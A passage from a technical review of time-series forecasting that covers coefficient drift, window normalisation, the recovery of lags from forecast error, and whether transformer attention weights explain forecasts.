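Here σ² is the noise variance, c is the ratio of inputs to training observations, and the last term is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. The first part is the error from fitting noise, as in the least squares calculation, and it vanishes as training data accumulate. The second part does not shrink with more data, and in the town example it equals 1 whether the model trained on one year or fifty.

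The formula behaves differently when there are more inputs than observations. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the squared coefficients sum to 0.25, and every coefficient changes sign after training. The extra error is then about 0.44 for a model with ten inputs per observation, compared with 2.0 for a model with one input for every two observations. The larger model shrinks its estimated coefficients so much that the sign change adds less error. It still does worse than predicting the average, which has an extra error of 0.25.

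Coqueret and Laguerre also study a trading strategy that buys more of an asset the higher its forecast return. Its expected return is proportional to the sum of the products of each input's old and new coefficients. If the new coefficients are unrelated to the old ones, the strategy earns nothing on average, and if they have reversed sign, it loses money. Simulations with 300 inputs and 100 observations matched the formula. Drift reduced the Sharpe ratio most when the signal was weak, and reduced it more in models with more inputs than observations.

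To see whether such changes occur in practice, Coqueret and Laguerre regressed monthly US stock returns on 14 economic indicators and past returns, using a rolling window of 15 years. An algorithm for detecting sudden changes split the coefficients first at December 1982, then at November 1963 and January 2002, and then at three more dates. These breaks are limited evidence of real changes because neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months. Estimation error alone therefore makes the coefficients drift slowly, and a change detector may find breaks even if the true coefficients are constant. Coqueret and Laguerre also chose the minimum length of a segment arbitrarily, and a shorter minimum produced many more breaks.

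The trading results also varied widely between periods. A strategy based on a large linear model earned about 4% a month over the full sample, but only 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. A setting that made the results steadier also pushed the average return towards zero.

Neural networks are prone to the same failure outside forecasting. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, trained a network to estimate the angle of a rotated handwritten digit from images in which each background colour usually appeared with a certain range of angles. On test images that paired every colour with every angle, the error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range. The network had used colour as a stand-in for rotation, but the problem was invisible on the part of the test set that resembled the training data.

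Attention computes new weights for each window, but as Chen and Wang point out, weights that depend on the input do not by themselves describe how the underlying process changes over time. A transformer could learn to forecast differently in heating years and air-conditioning years if the training data contained both and the window showed which one applied. If every training year was a heating year, it could not learn from that data how to forecast air-conditioning years.

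Another approach re-estimates part of the model for every window. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deep Time-index Models for Time Series Forecasting*, use a network that turns the position in time into a set of features. For each lookback window, a ridge regression finds the combination of features that best fits the window's values, and the model extends it over the horizon. Training adjusts the network so that combinations fitted to the past also work for the steps that follow. When trained without this objective, the network reproduced the past almost perfectly but could not extrapolate. The method can follow a pattern that changes between windows, but it assumes that the pattern lasts from the start of the window to the end of the horizon. It also forecasts from time alone, so it does not address a change in the link between temperature and demand.

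### Normalising each window

The most common repair is simpler and deals with changes in level and scale. In RevIN, short for reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each series over the lookback window. It subtracts μ from every value and divides by σ, forecasts in these units, and then reverses the calculation:

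x′ = (x − μ)/σ, then ŷ = μ + σŷ′

Suppose demand averages 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of 10 during training, and the town later grows until the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 15. If the daily pattern keeps its shape, the network receives the same normalized inputs in both periods. An output of 0.8 becomes 108 megawatts in the first period and 162 in the second, so the model does not have to extrapolate to levels it has never seen.

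Normalisation also reduces false links between random walks, but only when the correlation is computed over many windows. For two independent walks of 10,000 hours, the correlation between the raw levels has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Normalising each of 104 separate 96-hour windows makes the correlation over all the normalised values the average of 104 unrelated chance correlations, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05.

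Normalising a window does not remove spurious correlations within it. Subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so two random walks that happened to rise together over the last 96 hours look as closely related as before. A transformer that computes its weights between series from the current window still receives that spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues describe normalisation as preventing spurious regressions, which is true only across windows.

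Normalisation also cannot repair a relationship that has changed. In the town with the new air conditioners, normalising temperature and demand leaves the sign of their relationship reversed. Nor can it account for a change after the window ends, because μ and σ describe only the past.

Restoring the old mean and scale also assumes that the horizon will resemble the window, which is false for a series with a steady trend. If a series rises by 1 an hour, its average over the next 96 hours is 96 higher than its average over the last 96, a difference of about 3.5 of the window's standard deviations. A network can learn to add that amount when it detects a trend, but it starts from a wrong default. Liu and colleagues describe two successors to RevIN. Dish-TS uses a second model to predict the mean and scale of the horizon, and SAN does so patch by patch, but both still learn these predictions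 from past data.

### What normalisation erases

Several researchers object that normalisation can remove information the forecast needs, a problem known as over-stationarisation. For example, a window where demand moves between 99 and 101 can become identical to one where it moves between 50 and 150. If large swings tend to die down and small ones tend to persist, the model can no longer predict which will happen.

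Window normalisation removes even more information from the oil prices. If oil has cost 5 dollars more at one port than at the other throughout the window, subtracting each port's mean removes the gap completely. The forecaster then has no evidence that the prices should converge. Window normalisation thus has the same flaw as differencing, a flaw Granger later addressed with cointegration.

Passing μ and σ to the network as extra inputs would restore the information, but also the unfamiliar levels that normalisation was meant to remove. TimeBridge, proposed by Liu and colleagues, instead handles dependencies within and across series differently. Within each series, it subtracts a moving average from the patches before computing attention weights, then applies the weights to the original patches, which preserves the level. Across series, it compares longer stretches without normalising them,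 to keep long-run links such as the one between temperature and dew point, which usually stay close together.

They tested the choice by turning normalisation on and off in each stage. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

| Where the model normalises | Weather | Solar | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each series only | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.149 | 0.360 |
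| Nowhere | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.371 |
| In both stages | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.374 |
| Across series only | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.381 |

The proposed arrangement has the lowest error or ties for it on every data set, and the opposite arrangement is never better than the others. On weather and solar power the differences are about 1% or less, so a different random start to training might change the order. On traffic, normalising in both stages raises the error by about 4%, and normalising nowhere raises it by 3%. Both worries have some support here, but neither effect is large on these data. Daily cycles dominate several of these series, and a model can forecast a cycle well without information about whether two levels have drifted apart. Prices that wander and are pulled back together would be a harder test of what normalisation removes.

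## Can a model forecast well while relying on the wrong past values?

A model can forecast well from the wrong past values even when the data don't drift and no relationship changes, because a substitute such as a neighbouring lag can predict nearly as well as the true input. Qian and Qian work out when a low forecast error is good evidence that a model uses the right delay.

### A tiny gap in error can still reveal the right delay

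In the valve model, Yₜ = αUₜ₋d + noise, using the wrong delay adds to the squared error. Qian and Qian call this extra error the forecast margin, written Δ here. They call the delay recoverable if the whole recorded series contains enough information to distinguish it from other possible delays. In the valve example, Δ was 0.01 and the noise variance was 1.

A delay can be recoverable despite a tiny margin because the evidence accumulates. Suppose an engineer adds up the squared errors of both delays over the same n observations. The wrong delay's total is higher by nΔ on average, and noise with standard deviation σ makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of 2σ√(nΔ). The difference therefore grows faster than its own noise, and the wrong delay has the smaller total with probability

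Φ(−√(nΔ)/(2σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the valve, this probability is 31% after 100 minutes, 6% after 1,000 minutes and about 3 in 10 million after 10,000 minutes, or roughly a week.

The margin can even shrink to zero while the delay becomes easier to recover. The table gives the formula's values for a series of problems in which the margin falls as 1/√n and σ is 1.

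| Observations | Forecast margin | Chance of choosing the wrong delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00003% |

Simulations by Qian and Qian followed the same pattern. Each row is a different system because the margin of a fixed system does not shrink with more data.

Qian and Qian present forecasting and recovery as different uses of the data. In this simple model, though, the delay with the lowest total squared error is also the most likely one, so forecasting and recovery conflict only if someone judges the margin between the two delays' errors by its size. With 10,000 observations, chance moves each model's mean squared error by about 0.014, which is more than the margin of 0.01. If the engineer tested the two delays on separate weeks, the difference between their errors would have a standard deviation of 0.02, enough to hide the margin.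 If both are tested on the same week, most of the noise cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.002, a fifth of the margin.

### Re-fitting a wrong model hides part of its error

Many systems also have memory, so that the output depends partly on its own last value:

Yₜ = aYₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₋d + noise

Someone who fits this model with the wrong delay will normally re-estimate a and b too, and the new values partly compensate for the mistake. In one example from Qian and Qian, a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and the true delay is two steps. The input has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.85 between successive values, and the noise has variance 0.04. Using a delay of one step with the original coefficients raises the squared error by 0.075. Rescaling the wrong input reduces this increase to 0.069, and re-fitting both coefficients reduces it to 0.046.

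The last output helps because it depends on the input from three steps ago, which resembles the input from two steps ago. The remaining margin is b² times the part of the true input's variance that the model cannot predict from the wrong lag and the last output together.

The re-fitted model also misrepresents the system. Its coefficient on the last output is 0.59 instead of 0.3, and its coefficient on the input is 0.28 instead of 0.5. An engineer who took these numbers literally would conclude that the system depends on its last output about twice as strongly as it does, and on the input about half as strongly.

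Even the reduced margin more than doubles the error here, from 0.04 to 0.086, because the noise is so small. With a noise variance of 1, the margin after re-fitting would be about 0.065, and the wrong model's error would be only 6% higher than the right one's. Re-fitting did not widen the margin in any of the 48 settings Qian and Qian examined. After re-fitting, evidence against the wrong delay still accumulates with more observations, but more slowly.

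### When the lowest error guarantees the right choice

In practice, an analyst fits each candidate to limited data and scores it on a limited selection set. Each score therefore differs from the candidate's ideal error, the lowest error it could reach with the best possible coefficients. Let τ be the largest such difference among the candidates. Qian and Qian prove that the right structure is certain to have the lowest score if

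smallest forecast margin > 2τ

In the worst case, the right candidate's score is too high by τ and its closest rival's is too low by τ. If the margin is 0.05, the right candidate still wins by 0.01 when τ = 0.02, but the rival can win when τ = 0.03. The stability ratio is the smallest margin divided by 2τ, so a ratio above 1 guarantees the right choice.

The theorem also implies that a good score may not rule out reliance on a wrong delay. If using a wrong delay raises the error only 1% above the best possible, a forecaster within 2% of the best possible error may be using that delay.

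Qian and Qian checked the theorem on 450,000 simulated comparisons in which they knew the ideal errors. The wrong structure was never chosen in the 97,238 comparisons where the ratio exceeded 1, but it was chosen in 19.48% of the rest. The theorem rules out wrong choices when the ratio exceeds 1, so their absence only confirms that the simulation matches the theorem.

The other figure is more informative, because about four in five choices without a guarantee were still right. This is partly because τ includes errors that raise or lower every candidate's score together, which cannot change their order. In the valve example with 10,000 observations, the ratio would fall below 1 in about three out of four trials even with perfect training, although the comparison almost never picks the wrong delay. A ratio below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a choice is wrong.

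### Neural networks choosing between delays

Qian and Qian then ran the whole procedure with small neural networks, training a separate network for each candidate delay. They varied the memory, noise, input strength and input correlation. To make the task hard, they used noise variances from 1 to 16, margins of at most 0.25, 16 to 256 training examples per network, and selection sets of 8 to 128 examples.

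Choosing between two delays by the networks' scores gave the wrong one in 38.46% of 5,184 choices, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Least squares, which had exactly the right form for these data, was wrong in 37.50%, so the networks' flexibility was not the main problem. The ratio exceeded 1 in only 84 of the networks' choices, and all 84 were correct.

The stability ratio predicted wrong choices better than the margin alone, but only weakly for any single choice. Its logarithm had a correlation of −0.20 with choosing wrongly, compared with −0.08 for the logarithm of the margin. In a milder test with more data, 99.74% of choices were right. It is therefore possible to find a delay from forecast error when there are enough data for the strength of the signal.

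In another experiment, on the model without memory, Qian and Qian found that about 10% of all choices were wrong because the selection set was too small, although the trained networks were in the right order. In about 3%, training itself had put the networks in the wrong order. A larger selection set would mainly help with the first kind of error.

The stability ratio cannot be calculated for a real series because it requires the ideal errors, which are unknown. The experiments also assume a single fixed delay that is among the candidates. According to *Time series causal discovery with variable lags* (2026), reducing a relationship to one lag preserves accuracy only if that lag contains all the information in the others. If every link has two true lags, a method that reports one lag per link can find at most half of the true lags.

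A lag can also change during the recording. *ATEMPO* (2026) tested methods for finding lags on simulated systems where this happens. If the lag switches once, a single estimate for the whole recording is right at most half the time. Re-estimating the lag in each window avoids that limit but leaves less data for each estimate. The best existing method's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the windows shrank from 1,000 steps to 125.

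An ordinary transformer forecaster is less constrained than these networks because it reads the whole lookback window and never has to choose a single delay. It can rely on several neighbouring lags at once, and how it divides its reliance among them will barely affect the forecast error.

### Underspecification

This problem is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from cases where a misleading input improves the test score, because every trained copy should then have the same defect. Models from an underspecified procedure can behave differently on new kinds of data even if they differ only in their random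 seeds.

In a standard epidemic model, for example, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5% in the second. When a program fits β and D to the early curve, the pair it returns depends on its starting values.

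Enough ordinary data will identify the valve's delay, but in the epidemic, case counts cannot separate β from D until the number of people still at risk starts to fall.

D'Amour and colleagues also found the problem in real genetic data, where many variants are so closely correlated that they can stand in for one another. They built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using different variants from the same correlated groups. The models were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds. A model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

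A model can forecast well while relying on the wrong past values if neighbouring values are strongly correlated. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's error on ordinary data with its error after someone sets past values independently of one another. Suppose each value of a series with variance 1 equals 0.99 times the previous value plus noise with variance about 0.02. A model that predicts 0.49 times the last value plus 0.5 times the one before has a mean squared error of 0.025 on ordinary data, compared with 0.020 for the correct model. If someone sets the two past values independently, each still with variance 1, the first model's error rises to 0.52, while the correct model's stays at 0.020.

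Vankadara and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in neural forecasters. They trained pairs of models with the same design on hourly data, including electricity use and road traffic, and replaced the last value before the forecast with a random one. When the new value came from another series, the forecasts from two copies of WaveNet, a convolutional network, differed about ten times as much as on ordinary data. Those from two transformers differed only slightly more than usual. This is mild evidence in the transformers' favour, but nobody knows what would have followed the altered values, and two copies can make the same mistake.

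In the extreme case, one lag is an exact multiple of another. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes two forecasters, only one of which has the earlier lag in its formula. They make identical forecasts on every input that can occur, so ordinary data can't show which formula is right.

### Removing a relationship to see whether it matters

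A natural test is to remove a relationship from a trained model and measure how much the forecasts worsen. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Beyond Coefficients*, call a relationship forecast-necessary if removing it makes forecasts of later data worse by a statistically significant amount. They used a neural model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so they could remove one without changing the others. They trained it on 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries up to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2024.

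The size of an input's contribution did not predict whether removing it would make a significant difference. When the model forecast suffrage, an indicator of equal access contributed more than an indicator of equal protection before the law. Yet removing equal access made no significant difference, while removing equal protection gave a test statistic of 5.5, far above the usual threshold of about 1.6.

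"Necessary" is too strong a word for this result. Removing the equal protection indicator raised a squared error of 0.577 by about 0.00002, or 0.003%. The test can detect such a small change because it compares both sets of forecasts on the same observations, as in the valve example. It shows that the model uses the indicator consistently, but a forecaster could drop it with almost no loss of accuracy.

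Kuskova and colleagues also did not retrain the model after removing an input, and they acknowledge that a retrained model might have adapted by using the remaining inputs differently. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, explain why this matters. Suppose the target is the sum of two inputs and some noise, and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Shuffling one input in the test data raises the squared error by 2, whatever the correlation. Removing that input and refitting the model raises the error by only 0.02, because the other input contains nearly the same information.

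The test without retraining measures what this model uses. Tests with retraining, such as the forecast margin after re-fitting, measure whether the data contain a substitute for an input. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) treats the near-zero score of a highly correlated input as a bias and proposes a correction. The correction makes sense for learning an input's role, but the original score is the right one for deciding whether to stop collecting that input.

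### Reading causes off a forecaster

Some researchers hope that a model trained only to forecast will reveal which series drive which. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a neural sequence model, to predict the next step of several series. At first, the product of the model's input and output weights seemed to recover the true causal links.

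The result did not hold up in the researchers' own checks. A linear model of the same size did as well or better on all six artificial data sets. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system with known links, Mamba's weights scored 0.72 and a standard Granger causality test scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Data from simulated interventions had seemed to favour the neural method, but about 60% of that advantage came from having more data. Attention weights, which many people read as evidence of dependence, come from the same kind of training.

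Forecast error identifies links much better when no other input can replace the true one. In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) simulated two independent chaotic systems of three variables each and forecast each variable from every possible set of the others. Forecasts that used both other variables from the same system had errors several orders of magnitude lower than forecasts that used neither. The method separated the two systems but did not establish the direct links within each one, because variables with no direct link can still carry information about one another.

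Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, trained one network on all series together and then dropped each series in turn from its inputs. On simulated groups of three series with 1,000 time steps, the method scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same scale that Lade and colleagues used. Because these simulations had few inputs and the noise was independent across series, the network had little opportunity to substitute one series for another. Electricity meters in one city would be a harder test because they all follow the same daily cycle.

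An analyst can check for substitution before training. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) uses the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the inputs vary in. For two inputs with equal variance, it is 2 when they are uncorrelated and about 1.01 when their correlation is 0.99. The paper studies interactions, where one variable changes the effect of another. When the two variables that changed another's effect had a correlation of 0.99, the model identified them correctly in none of ten runs, even with 25,000 observations.

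Kuskova and colleagues also train the model twice from different random starts, because a high effective rank is not enough. On Beijing air-quality data, both runs indicated that temperature changes the link between nitrogen dioxide and ozone, as chemistry predicts. On economic development data, the variable that mattered differed between the two runs. Such a difference is a good reason to reject a finding, but agreement is weaker support because both runs can make the same mistake.

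The most direct remedy is to change the input deliberately. If the engineer moves the valve by 2 units a minute instead of 0.1, the forecast margin rises from 0.01 to 4. The formula for the valve then gives the same confidence after 25 minutes as after a week of normal operation. If the engineer also chooses the movements at random, any response that follows them at a fixed delay is hard to attribute to another cause. Someone forecasting inflation or share prices can rarely do this, and has to rely on periods when the candidate inputs happened not to move together.

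## Do attention weights show what a transformer forecaster uses?

Attention weights show how a transformer mixes its tokens, but they are often a poor guide to which past values its forecasts depend on. Many forecasting papers plot the weights as a heat map and take the largest ones to mark the parts of the past that matter. *U-Former ODE* (2026), which presents a forecaster for irregularly sampled series, plots the patches with the largest weights and notes how similar they look. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) treats attention weights as evidence of the patterns a model has learned, but also finds that they are spread out to almost the same degree in every layer of twelve models.

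Such a reading assumes that the weights describe the model faithfully. If so, moving weight from one token to another should change the forecast.

### What a weight leaves out

In a linear model, the coefficient on a lag gives that lag's whole effect. An attention weight gives only part of it. Chen and Wang compare a single attention head with a vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts several series from their joint past. The autoregression has a separate table of coefficients for each lag, and these can be positive or negative. In the attention head, the lag i steps back contributes

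aᵢ D v(yₜ₋ᵢ)

where aᵢ is the attention weight, v turns the observation into a value vector, and D maps that vector to the forecast. The weight is never negative, and v and D are the same at every lag.

Suppose yesterday has an attention weight of 0.7 and the same day last week has 0.3. If D v is 0.1 for yesterday and −5 for last week, yesterday adds 0.07 to the forecast and last week subtracts 1.5. A heat map of the weights would highlight yesterday, even though last week changes the forecast more.

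Information also bypasses attention. Each transformer block adds a token's previous vector to the attention output through a residual connection, so a token keeps its own content whatever the attention weights are. PatchTST then joins all the token vectors end to end and applies one linear output layer. With 42 patches, vectors of length 128 and a horizon of 96, that layer has about 516,000 weights, none of which appear in an attention map. They can combine Monday's patch with Thursday's even if attention contributes nothing.

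Researchers first debated this question for text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed a classifier's output, and that the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that some altered weights favoured irrelevant words without changing the classification. On the other side, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that although many heads are dispensable, the few that a model needs may still explain its behaviour. It also warns that heads with clear, readable patterns are sometimes dispensable.

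### Replacing the attention matrix

Liang and colleagues asked whether forecasters need learned weights. They trained PatchTST, which attends across patches of one series, and iTransformer, which attends across series, with several substitutes for the attention matrix. An identity matrix lets each token attend only to itself. A uniform matrix gives each token a plain average of all tokens. A fixed matrix has weights that are learned in training and then stay the same for every window. A matrix of zeros removes attention's contribution, so PatchTST doesn't combine patches until the output layer and iTransformer forecasts each series from its own past.

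The table gives the mean squared error at a horizon of 96 steps. The four ETT data sets contain readings from electricity transformers.

| Data set | Learned | Identity | Zeros | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| ETTm2 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |

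Learned attention never clearly gave the lowest error. At 720 steps on ETTh1, its error was 0.559, compared with 0.459 for the identity matrix, although results with learned attention varied a great deal between training runs.

Liang and colleagues report these figures twice, once for PatchTST and once for iTransformer, with identical values at every horizon, so one set must be mislabelled. The figures probably belong to iTransformer, because PatchTST has lower errors on these data elsewhere in the same paper (0.383 on ETTh1 and 0.153 on Weather).

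Attention improved PatchTST's accuracy only slightly in an independent test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, trained the model from scratch with the attention output fixed at zero. Its error was 2.0% higher than the full model's, averaged over eight data sets. The increase was largest on Traffic (5.4%), Weather (4.3%) and Electricity (3.1%), and the model without attention did better on exchange rates.

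Liang and colleagues also found that using zeros lost a little accuracy on Electricity and Traffic, while the uniform and fixed matrices lost none. On those datasets, letting tokens exchange information seems to help, but how much weight each token gets seems to matter little. *RAM* (2024), which replaced attention with feed-forward layers, had already reported that removing attention reduces accuracy somewhat. Liang and colleagues attribute the loss in *RAM* to the smaller number of parameters, so they prefer the identity and uniform matrices, which keep the value and output matrices in use.

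*Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025) compared models with and without attention on 28 combinations of data set and forecast horizon. Attention helped significantly in one, Traffic at 720 steps, and hurt significantly in six.

One reason a fixed matrix can do so well may be that learned attention weights change little from window to window. *Self-Gating Attention for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (2026) builds on this by splitting the attention scores into a matrix shared by all windows and a correction for the current one. To the extent that the shared matrix dominates, a heat map for a particular forecast mostly shows a pattern common to all windows, and does little to explain that forecast.

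Liang and colleagues describe their results for foundation models as consistent with the rest, but replacing the learned attention weights substantially raised the error in some of these models. In Timer, the identity matrix raised the error on Electricity from 0.133 to 0.155 (17%) and on Traffic by 13%, while the uniform matrix raised each by only about 2%. Lag-Llama's results varied by dataset. On exchange rates, its error was 0.015 with learned weights, 0.019 with uniform weights and 0.115 with the identity matrix, but on hospital data all three replacements had lower errors than the learned weights.

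Timer probably loses accuracy without attention because it generates the series one token at a time and has no output layer that combines information from the whole window. Without attention, a token can't use information from earlier ones. PatchTST has such an output layer, and a model that has one can do without attention at little loss of accuracy.

### Disturbing a model after training

Training without attention lets the rest of the network compensate. To find out what a finished model relies on, Liang and colleagues disturbed the weights after training, replacing the attention matrix with

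A = (1 − α) · softmax(scores + noise) + α/T

where T is the number of tokens. At α = 1 every token gets the same weight, and with α = 0 and a lot of noise the weights become nearly random. The forecasts hardly suffered in either case. When they applied a similar disturbance to the feed-forward layers, the error rose sharply, and they concluded that the model's ability sits in those layers.

Noise in the attention scores is more constrained than noise inside a feed-forward layer, because each row of attention weights still adds up to one and the output remains a weighted average of the same value vectors. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for ranking attention below the feed-forward layers than for concluding that the attention weights matter little.

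Kim and Kim went further and set the entire attention output of trained models to zero. The table shows the resulting increase in squared error alongside the increase from training PatchTST without attention from the start.

| Data set | PatchTST, attention zeroed after training | PatchTST, trained without attention | iTransformer, attention zeroed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
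| ETTh2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| ETTm1 | 17.6% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| ETTm2 | 11.4% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| Weather | 34.8% | 4.3% | 28.8% |
| Electricity | 22.5% | 3.1% | 38.0% |
| Exchange rates | 11.4% | −2.6% | −1.6% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 5.4% | 62.3% |

A trained PatchTST clearly uses its attention layers on most of these data, but another network trained without them forecasts almost as well. As with correlated inputs, removing a part from a fitted model tests whether that model relies on it, whereas refitting without the part tests whether accurate forecasts require it. Some of the error added by removing attention from the trained model may also come from the disruption itself, because the later layers learned to work with inputs that included the attention output.

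The two papers' results are compatible if a trained model depends on the mixture that attention produces but not on its exact proportions, which are all that an attention map shows. Setting the output to zero removes the mixture, while evening out the weights only makes it cruder.

### Longer patches and missing positions

Liang and colleagues also lengthened PatchTST's patches step by step. With a window of 336 values, patches of 16 give 21 tokens and an attention matrix of 441 weights. A patch as long as the window gives a single token, whose only possible attention weight is 1. The error barely changed as the patches grew.

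This shows that PatchTST can do without using attention to compare stretches of the past. Those stretches may still be relevant to each other, because a single long token contains all of them and the feed-forward layers can relate them. Kim and Kim instead shrank each token to a single value and then zeroed attention in the trained model. The resulting increase in error was larger on three data sets, for example 28% rather than 18% on ETTm1, but on Weather it fell from 35% to 6%. How much a forecaster relies on attention therefore depends on token length, which is chosen before training.

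Attention gets the order of tokens from the positional encoding added to each one. In another test, Liang and colleagues set these encodings to zero in two trained models. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which classifies images by cutting them into patches, fell from 89.8% to 32.4% on a ten-class task, while PatchTST's squared error stayed at 0.142. Neighbouring positions had similar encodings in the vision transformer but not in PatchTST.

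PatchTST's forecasts depend on the order of the patches because its output layer has separate weights for each patch position. The attention layers seem to compare patches without regard to when they occurred. High attention weights on recent patches in such a model are therefore weak evidence that attention has learned to favour recent data.

The vision transformer's accuracy did depend on its attention weights. Replacing them with uniform weights in the first four of its eight blocks cut accuracy from 89.8% to 82.1%, while the same change in the last four blocks cut it to 44.2%.

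### A series with known events

Liang and colleagues built a synthetic series in which the past values that matter are known, because real series don't come with that information. The series is the sum of a sine wave with amplitude 1, a small triangular bump every 80 steps, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. Each bump is half as tall as the value of a hidden state, and the current state governs which state comes next. A state with value 1 therefore produces a bump 20 times the noise's standard deviation.

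With a window of 336 steps and patches of 16, four or five of the 21 patches contain an event. To forecast the next bump, a model should attend to the latest one and apply the rule. PatchTST did not learn to do this. Over 51,200 samples, its attention weights on event patches had almost the same distribution as its weights on the other patches. The move from state 0 to state 1 is random, so no model could predict it well, but PatchTST also made mistakes on state 2, even though the move to that state is certain. It did worse on state 3, where it often forecast a bump of value 1, or between 1 and 2, when the true value was 2. A version with sixteen attention heads did no better than one with a single head, and most of its heads spread their weights almost evenly.

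In the example that Liang and colleagues plot, the latest event gets almost no attention. But that event has the value 0, and by their formula a bump of value 0 has no height. The model would have had to detect that a bump was missing at the expected time, which is harder than detecting a bump. The aggregate figures don't depend on this case.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reading attention maps than it may seem. The model missed the events, its map showed this, and its forecasts were wrong in the way one would then expect, so the map was a fairly good guide on this series. The model failed at learning, and noise can't explain that failure because there was hardly any. The fault may lie in how attention trains, as with Ilbert and colleagues' transformer, which recovered its linear rule only after a change of training method.

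### Is the embedding to blame?

Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the embedding, the learned map from a patch to a vector. A language model's embedding gives each word its own vector, and training can place words with related meanings near each other. A forecaster usually multiplies the patch's raw values by a matrix. This can stretch and rotate the waveform but can't create a concept such as "an event has just happened", so attention has nothing useful to compare.

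The algebra bears out part of this. If W is the embedding matrix and x and z are two patches, the score in the first layer, leaving aside position, is

(W_Q W x) · (W_K W z)

where W_Q and W_K produce the query and the key. Two linear maps in a row amount to one, so the first attention layer compares raw patches through a single table of weights, and the embedding adds nothing that W_Q and W_K could not do themselves.

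As evidence, Liang and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values and trained everything else. PatchTST's error changed by at most 0.001 on seven data sets. But this result would follow from the same algebra whether linear embeddings are good or bad, since W_Q and W_K can adjust to any W. The test shows that training the embedding is unnecessary, but not whether a better kind of embedding would make attention useful.

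Their other tests suggest that linearity is not the main cause. On the Weather data, they replaced PatchTST's embedding with a small nonlinear network, and then with one that had a residual connection. Uniform attention was still about as good as learned attention, with errors of 0.155 and 0.154 for the nonlinear network and 0.155 and 0.158 for the residual version. Adding more transformer blocks, which might have built better features before the later attention layers, did not help much and sometimes led to overfitting. They acknowledge that there must be a more fundamental cause than the linear embedding.

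Kim and Kim trained linear classifiers to read properties of a patch from its token at successive points in PatchTST. Right after the embedding, a classifier could tell whether the patch was rising or falling at least 95% of the time. Classifiers that sorted patches into four groups by volatility, roughness or irregularity were right only 28% to 55% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After the first block, these scores were about 27 percentage points higher on average, and the feed-forward layer contributed 20 of those points. The first attention layer therefore receives tokens that carry limited information, as Liang and colleagues argue. Later layers receive richer tokens, yet PatchTST performs almost as well when trained without attention. Kim and Kim chose the properties by hand, so attention might need others that the tokens never encode.

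Liang and colleagues suggest that a patch contains too little information, though they have not tested this separately. PatchTST expands 16 numbers into a vector of 128, whereas an image patch in a standard vision transformer starts with 768. A simpler possibility is that weights that change with the window rarely improve benchmark results, because daily and weekly cycles are much the same from one window to the next and a fixed combination of past values captures them.

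### Where the weights do matter

If a model forecasts equally well with uniform weights, its attention map explains little about those forecasts. Attention may still help on data with richer dependencies, and a few results suggest where. *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) compared its full attention mechanism with reduced versions on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Weather. The full version was nearly always best, and its lead was largest on Weather, which has 21 series, compared with seven in each of the other two.

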